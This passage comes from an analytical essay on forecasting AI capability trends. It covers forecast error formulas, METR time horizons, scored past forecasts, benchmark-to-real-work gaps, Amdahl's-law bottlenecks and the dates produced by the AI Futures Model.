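Errors also grow with the forecast period. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

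### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if the cost ends a year higher than predicted, the forecast continues from that higher cost instead of returning to the old trend line.

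Two things can then go wrong with a forecast. New shocks accumulate, and their variance (the square of their typical size) is proportional to the number of years ahead. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong, because it is an average over a limited number of noisy years, and that mistake repeats in every future year. Together they give

typical error = K · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the volatility (the typical size of one year's shock), τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term under the root comes from new shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast covers more years than the record, the growth rate estimate contributes more error than new shocks do.

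Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by hindcasting. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. A version of the model that included this effect matched the errors well, though Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the effect to produce that match. Longer records gave smaller errors, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried.

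### A worked example for time horizons

GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in almost three years, or 2.5 a year, so m is 3.

Three changes are too few to estimate the volatility, K. When K is estimated from the same short record of m changes, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and infinite for three. K therefore has to be assumed, and the example below uses one doubling a year. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also more volatile, and fitted two curves to that relationship. At 2.5 doublings a year, one curve gives a K of 1.1 doublings and the other 1.9. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost only about 1.2 times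 a year.

With K equal to 1, the typical error is 1.2 doublings after one year, 2.4 after three and 3.7 after five. An 80% range extends 1.28 typical errors on either side of the central forecast. The last column uses twice the squared error, as the hindcasts suggest it should.

| Years after February 2026 | Central forecast | 80% range | 80% range, squared error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 hours | 24 to 190 hours | 16 to 290 hours |
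| 3 | 2,200 hours | 250 to 19,000 hours | 100 to 47,000 hours |
| 5 | 70,000 hours | 2,700 to 1.8 million hours | 710 to 6.8 million hours |

By the fifth year, the range in the last column runs from about four months to more than 3,000 years of full-time work. With a K of 1.9, even the simpler three-year range would run from 35 to about 136,000 hours.

The same uncertainty looks more manageable when expressed as a date. Under the simpler formula with K equal to 1, the central forecast reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in January 2029, with an 80% range from about February 2028 to November 2030.

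One result is already available for comparison. The central forecast for November 2026 is 44 hours, and the best models that month could reportedly finish tasks about a work week long. The match is encouraging but weak evidence for the forecast, since any result from 19 to 104 hours would have fallen within the 80% range.

Starting from GPT-2 in 2019 instead gives seven yearly changes and a slower drift, about 2.1 doublings a year. The central three-year forecast falls from 2,200 hours to about 860, with a range of 140 to 5,400. The range is narrower because the record is longer, but the formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so the narrower range is an improvement only if growth in 2019 is still a useful guide to growth now.

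### Why AI may not fit the method

Farmer and Lafond mostly used yearly costs for whole industries, where one company's bad year has a limited effect. But a few laboratories set nearly all the AI records. If the leading laboratory holds back a model for three months, the frontier can fall more than half a doubling below trend without any change in what researchers know how to do.

The laboratories aren't independent of each other either. They compete for the same chips and copy each other's methods. After OpenAI showed that training models to reason worked, others soon did it too. Fifteen frontier models therefore provide much less information than fifteen unrelated measurements would. The spread of reasoning training also suggests that AI progress can come in large shared jumps, whereas the formula assumes many shocks drawn from a bell curve.

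A random walk forecast also treats the newest measurement as exact, but METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly as wide as the 95% range that the simpler formula gives for a year of growth. Starting from a trend line through several models reduces this problem, although Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value worked better for ordinary technologies, especially over short periods.

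The most serious difficulty is that the evidence for the method's reliability comes from other cases. Farmer and Lafond could trust their solar forecast because the same procedure had worked on dozens of technologies. None of their series measured AI capability, and nobody has a comparable set of old AI trends to test the method on. The ranges in the table are therefore better read as a minimum margin of error.

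### How forecasts of AI have turned out

People have scored some AI forecasts against actual results. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley launched a contest to predict the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by the following summer, but the best model got 50.3%. Almost all of the gain came from Google's Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

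Forecasters did better the next year. The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, and forecasts on the site Metaculus were about as accurate. But the contest's forecasters put far too little probability on the actual MMLU score, missing badly on that benchmark for the second year in a row.

In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) initially gave a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. The record passed that level a year early. The superforecasters had not anticipated Minerva, and they raised their forecasts in a later round. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval should be.

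More recent scores come from a survey Epoch AI analyzed, in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
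| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts.

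The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, so it grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Many participants expected it to double or triple, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the right starting figure.

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. An older review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in compute. In the 2025 survey, forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern about AI but badly underestimated revenue. Shifting every estimate upward to correct for past pessimism would have made some of these forecasts worse, so widening the range is safer.

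### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published end-of-year predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. A year of growth at METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days would have raised it to about 17 hours, and a year at the faster doubling time of 131 days to about 33 hours. Cotra's median fell between these figures, as a compromise between the old trend and the apparent speed-up.

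Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra gave more weight to the results behind the estimate than to the exact number. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

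The work-week horizon reported in November is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well short of the revised forecast, though the comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. January's median was too low, but the revision went too far unless METR measures a much longer horizon before the year ends. One surprising model was a good reason to raise the forecast, but its measurement was too noisy and too close to the limit of the test to justify raising it fourfold.

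Cotra's original range was also a little narrow. With K equal to 1, a three-year record and a median of 24 hours, the formula gives a 20th percentile of about 12 hours and an 80th percentile of about 47 hours.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade how quickly events were following the scenario. A grade of 100% means that events kept up with the scenario, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

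In most of its quantitative misses, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It valued OpenAI's fictional counterpart at $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation that OpenAI reached in October. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, partly because the authors had overestimated the effect at the start. The main exception was OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.

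The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. The 80% horizons were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the originally published curve, which contained an error.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The authors had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean events had sped up. They counted public concern about AI as their biggest error. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and AI companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. One of the authors, replying to Second Thoughts, said revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and valuation was roughly back on trend.

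A forecaster can use such grades to lengthen a timetable. An event that AI 2027 placed 24 months after publication would come after 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and after 27 months at 90%. The ten-month difference comes entirely from how people graded the same scenario.

The margin of error for a date should also be at least as wide as the swings in the forecaster's own estimates over the past year. FutureSearch (2026), a group of forecasters who had expected slower progress than AI 2027, reports that the scenario's authors moved toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then returned to earlier dates in early 2026.

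The margin of error should also allow for flaws in the model. The original AI 2027 model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms human coders. Lifland chose a personal median of 2030 to allow for unknown flaws, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

### The trends nobody remembers

All these methods depend on which past trends people examine. Moore's law is the usual example of a reliable exponential because it lasted for decades. Few people cite the trend in processor clock speeds, which stalled in the mid-2000s.

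Suppose there are 100 exponential trends, and each has a 50% chance of breaking in any decade. After 30 years, about 12 are left. Someone who studied only those 12 would find a perfect record, though each still has a 50% chance of breaking in the next ten years.

Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data, which excluded any that people abandoned early. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it relied on information that forecasters at the time would not have had.

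Nuclear power was one of the 13. It became commercial in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Leaving nuclear power out of the sample makes cost trends look more dependable than they were for the people betting on them.

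Farmer and Lafond kept technologies whose trends changed partway through, so their error estimates reflect some of these shifts. Their results hardly changed when they removed half the technologies at random, which shows that no small group of technologies drives them. But this check can't correct for technologies that never entered the sample.

METR's chart has a similar selection problem. It became famous partly because it showed several years of steady growth, while many other measures of AI progress have flattened or saturated without attracting much attention. The chart therefore overstates how steady a typical AI trend is.

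A forecaster can allow for this by assigning a separate probability to a break in the trend. If there were a one-in-five chance that growth would soon stall, leaving the time horizon at around 50 hours, the bottom of the three-year 80% range in the worked example would fall from 250 hours to about 50, while the top would hardly move.

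## Checking whether test gains carry over to real work

A forecaster could predict METR's time horizon for 2028 perfectly and still be wrong about what AI will do in a real office that year, because tests leave out much of what makes work hard. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tests and real work. In the tests, for example, a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require economizing on a scarce resource. Lee points out that goals at work can also change partway through a project, and that people may disagree afterward about whether it went well.

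AI therefore tends to do worse on real work than on tests. How far this pushes back a forecast's dates depends on whether the gap stays the same or grows.

### Constant gaps and widening gaps

If AI's time horizon on real work is always the same fraction of its horizon on a test, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The real-work horizon then reaches any given length later than the test horizon does, and the delay is one doubling time for each doubling in the gap between them. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about two years at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

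If the horizon at work doubles more slowly than the horizon on the test, the gap grows exponentially. In the table, the test horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. The work horizon starts at 24 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months in the third column and every 7.2 months in the last.

| Months from start | Test | Work, constant gap | Work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
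| 12 | 403 hours | 4 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 24 | 4,060 hours | 41 hours | 4 hours |
| 36 | 41,000 hours | 410 hours | 13 hours |

The test horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 20 months. If the gap stays constant, the work horizon gets there after 44 months, a delay of two years that is the same for any target. If the gap widens, the work horizon gets there after 88 months, a delay of almost six years that is longer for more distant targets.

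After seven months, though, the widening gap has only doubled, and many time-horizon estimates could be off by that much. A forecaster needs a long record to tell whether the gap is widening.

### How the trend differs between kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on other groups' benchmarks. Most benchmarks report only an overall percentage, so METR usually had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. It then calculated the horizon that would produce the reported score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's.

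| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

The gap in computer use looks constant. A 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the gap may have had a simple cause. Despite this weakness, OSWorld scores rose steeply during 2025.

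The gap between coding and self-driving appears to be widening. If coding horizons double every 4 months and self-driving horizons every 20, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold each year. Self-driving was also the only measure in the comparison that came from real use rather than a benchmark. This casts doubt on the assumption that the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant, although one company's cars are weak evidence about office work.

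METR said it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. The gap could plausibly widen because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that take few resources to run and score, as benchmark tasks nearly always do. People may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

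For some kinds of work, a time horizon may not make sense. On a video-understanding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean it could do 16 hours of human work. A question about a long video isn't necessarily harder, and a person can skip through the video to find the answer. METR likewise found that the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether o1 could do it.

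### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Better evidence comes from tasks people needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's research staff gave them between January and July. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* extended the record to October.

Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

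Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some entries are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
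|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

These differences matter because research involves many kinds of work. Suppose a small project has one infrastructure task, one launch, one monitoring task and one analysis. If success on each task is independent of the others, an agent would complete all four without help about 7% of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58).

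OpenAI explained its method in September. The sample came from ordinary use, so researchers chose which tasks to hand over. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the human time was estimated, not measured. The published chart left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, since success is harder to judge on messy work. September's successes also included tasks in which a person intervened, as happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI describes the November figures, by contrast, as tasks that agents completed on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI had also updated its methodology by November, so a forecaster shouldn't combine the September and November figures into one trend.

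The choice of tasks could bias the trend in either direction. Success rises even without better agents if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, but it rises more slowly than the agents improve if researchers respond by giving them harder work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. OpenAI had said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would make the trend understate improvement unless the estimates of human time fully captured the extra difficulty.

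### Naam's case against the charts

The writer Ramez Naam used these data in November to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. In Naam's analysis, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon release. Naam's horizons based on capability-index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the real-work figures more than a hundredfold.

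Naam accepts that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a 41-fold gap is a delay of only about 19 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the charts.

The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in AI's favor. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because some tasks are ambiguous or impossible and the agent's tools sometimes break. This adjustment can matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the success curve is as shallow as OpenAI's October figures imply, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by almost a factor of three.

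The size of the gap also depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people who were new to the project, and such people can take 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, this could shrink the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that METR expected familiarity with the code to produce a gap of up to tenfold, but argues that the actual gap is too large for this to explain. That argument holds for a tenfold correction but may not for an 18-fold one.

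The long horizons in the comparison also come from extending the five-points-per-doubling rule to untested task lengths. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview has the highest 80% horizon, at 4 hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although a fair comparison would use a newer model.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to support. Google published figures for only one period, so the claim rests on four months of data from OpenAI. Over four months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every 7.2 months grows 1.5-fold. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could hide or create a difference that small.

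OpenAI's figures are consistent with very different growth rates. The next table applies METR's success curve to the two task lengths in the November report, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the ranges. The curve's steepness can differ between March and October or stay the same.

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, steepness differs | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
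| 50%, same steepness | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, steepness differs | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80%, same steepness | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the steepness differs, the 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam argues, but if the steepness is the same, gains on real work kept pace with those on METR's chart. METR found that a common steepness best predicted its own test results, but that may not be true of OpenAI's tasks. The 80% rows also extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so success rates on short tasks would be better evidence.

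At 50% success, the October horizon is a little over two hours on either assumption, while the horizon reported for METR's tasks is a work week. METR's is 16 to 18 times as long, a difference of about 15 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

Naam is right that a horizon on METR's chart greatly overstates the length of task that AI can do unaided inside these companies. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. A year of results on a fixed mix of tasks, compared with the times taken by people who know the project, would make it much clearer whether it is.

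A critic told Hanania that exponential growth on METR's chart, the ECI and RE-Bench suggested very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cited Naam's article as a sign that such graphs can mislead. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's real tasks and METR's.

AI can also be useful without an 80% success rate. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

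### Work that needs judgment

The tasks in OpenAI's data had outcomes that a classifier could recognize. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

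METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Clearing the bar evidently doesn't require producing something METR would use, and the ratings are too coarse to give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR tried another approach earlier in 2026, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six models a real research project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

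Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and its own operating costs. METR then estimated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

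GPT-5 could do tasks that take people about two hours on METR's ordinary test, yet it added nothing to the speedrun. The speedrun was unusually hard because the models started from a record that many people had already improved. Most of the human effort had also gone into ideas that failed, and a test whose tasks have known solutions doesn't measure the ability to choose between ideas. METR ran the trial before the latest generation of models, so its results are more useful as a warning about older time horizons than as a measure of what AI can do now.

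### When half the job gets faster

Even if AI gets exponentially better at some parts of a job, the job as a whole may speed up only a little. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If f is one half, the speed-up can never exceed 2, because the rest of the work still takes half the original time even if AI's part takes none.

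| Speed of AI's part | AI does 50% of the job | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 4× | 1.6× | 3.1× | 3.9× |
| 16× | 1.9× | 6.4× | 14× |
| 256× | 2.0× | 9.7× | 72× |
| no time at all | 2× | 10× | 100× |

Suppose AI does half of a job and its speed doubles every four months, while the other half of the job gets no faster. Output rises by 60% in the first eight months, but only another 25% over the next two years. Someone who measured output accurately would conclude that progress had stalled, even though the AI's speed was still growing exponentially.

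Output starts growing quickly again when AI takes over more of the remaining work. Cutting the human share of the work from 50% to 25% raises the limit on output from 2 to 4 times its original level, and cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the limit from 50 to 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore makes the biggest difference, and output could jump after years of modest gains.

Bottlenecks could help explain why individuals report much larger gains than are estimated for whole companies. For example, Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls, while METR estimated a rough doubling for the company. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

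OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to be another limit. For example, if AI makes half of a job nine times as fast, people spend 90% of the remaining time on the other half. At OpenAI, people still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, though for GPT-6.2 Astra some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

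Checking the work is a bottleneck too. TechRadar notes that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Suppose checking an agent's work takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and a person has to redo every failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the human time per task, as a share of the original, is

0.2 + (1 − p)

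At March's success rate of 23%, handing a two-to-four-hour task to an agent saves only 3% of the time the task would otherwise take. October's rate was twice as high, at 46%, which raises the saving to 26%, and a rate of 80% would raise it to 60%. But even an agent that always succeeded would make the work only five times as fast unless checking also got quicker.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. When experiments become easier to run, a researcher can run ten rough ones instead of planning one carefully, using computing power in place of some scarce judgment. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown a lot. The twofold limit therefore applies to doing the same work faster, and people may gain more than that by changing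 how they work.

A forecast of when AI will do a whole job should be based on the skill that reaches the required level last. Suppose a job needs both coding and judgment on projects lasting 40 hours. If AI can already do the coding, but its horizon for judgment is 24 minutes and doubles every 7.2 months, full automation is four years away at that pace. Faster progress in coding wouldn't bring the date forward unless it also sped up progress in judgment.

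## Turning a trend into a date for transformative AI

The chart doesn't show which event to predict or how high the measured quantity will be when it happens, so a forecaster has to decide both before turning the trend into a date.

### From 40 hours to a working year

The forecaster names a milestone, chooses the level of the measure that corresponds to it, counts the doublings between today's level and that one, and multiplies that count by the doubling time. The forecaster then adjusts the result for delays and expected changes in pace.

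Suppose the milestone is an AI that can replace a software engineer, and the forecaster decides that this requires a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. In November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours. The target is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. AI would reach it in 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in 40 months if it doubles every seven.

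The 2,000-hour threshold could be too high or too low. Companies split long projects into pieces, so an AI that can finish a month's work alone might be enough. But replacing an engineer may take the judgment that people build up over a decade on the same system. The table shows the date for each threshold, counting from November 2026.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
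|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 1 working year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

Raising the required level tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the faster pace and almost two at the slower one. If the required level is a one-year horizon, switching from the faster pace to the slower one, which nearly doubles the doubling time, delays the date by about 19 months. Raising the requirement from one month to 100 years delays it by three years even at the faster pace. The choice of level can therefore matter as much as the growth rate, although it gets much less attention and never comes with a confidence interval.

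The range in the table isn't far-fetched. Daniel Kokotajlo has wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project blog proposed the most that one person could achieve in a lifetime as a natural upper limit. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, or 11 doublings from 40 hours.

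The level also includes a success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about eight months at the faster pace, given the usual fivefold gap.

If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months for a year and then rises to 7.2, the horizon reaches a working year after 29 months instead of 20. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months after that first year, it takes 16 months. Halving the pace adds twice as much time as doubling it removes, so a forecaster who thinks the two equally likely should expect a slightly later date, on average, than the constant trend gives. Any gap between performance on tests and on real work adds further delay.

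### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra followed the same steps in 2020, using training compute instead of time horizons. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, mostly from biological quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain. Cotra then projected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050.

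Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires, which looked like guesswork, has held up well. That verdict is premature, since nobody has yet built transformative AI. The essay is more convincing about the growth rate. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the gain at about 200%. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that error alone lengthens a 20-year wait to about 31 years.

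Cotra had written at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast she had thought about least. Her estimate of it rested mainly on one study of how far the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen. By 2020 that was an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas algorithms for the hardest tasks were improving much faster.

### How the AI Futures Model sets a date

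The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has published the most detailed current attempt to turn trends into dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's original forecasting model that December. Three of its milestones matter most here:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
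- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of a company's AI research, including choosing what to investigate as well as the best human researcher does.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the original version, a forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converted it into a required amount of effective compute. It then projected effective compute forward, with slower growth if companies ran short of chips or money and faster growth as AI took over more of the research. Running the model many times with different settings produced a range of dates.

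By default, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Replacing this assumption with a plain exponential, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, moved the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Then shortening the current doubling time to about four months moved it to 2030.

With Eli Lifland's settings, the new model's date for a similar coding milestone was about five years later than the old model's. Roughly two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research, because the old model had a bug and did not account for diminishing returns. The other three came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, accounting for the compute that experiments need, and revised settings, at a year each. AI Futures Project acknowledged that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

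### What moved the dates in 2026

The group revised its forecasts three times during 2026.

| Update | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | METR's new tasks, and results for three more models | data |
| April | Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | mostly data |
| April | Required 80% horizon cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo) | judgment |
| August | Coding speed-up and revenue added as alternative measures | judgment about method |
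| November | AI-caused acceleration put at 1.7-fold | METR's measurements and a guess by METR |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said they cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because of how impressive they found Claude Opus 4.6. No measurement shows that an Automated Coder needs one year rather than three. The change probably affected their forecast less than the new doubling time did. At 5.5 months per doubling, a plain exponential takes 69 months to raise the 80% horizon from one hour to three working years. Cutting the doubling time to four months saves 19 months, and then lowering the target to one year saves only six more.

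Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update lists no change in the horizon that Lifland required.

By August the group had grown unhappy with time horizons as the main measure, because nobody could say which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. The waiting time is

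t = T · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

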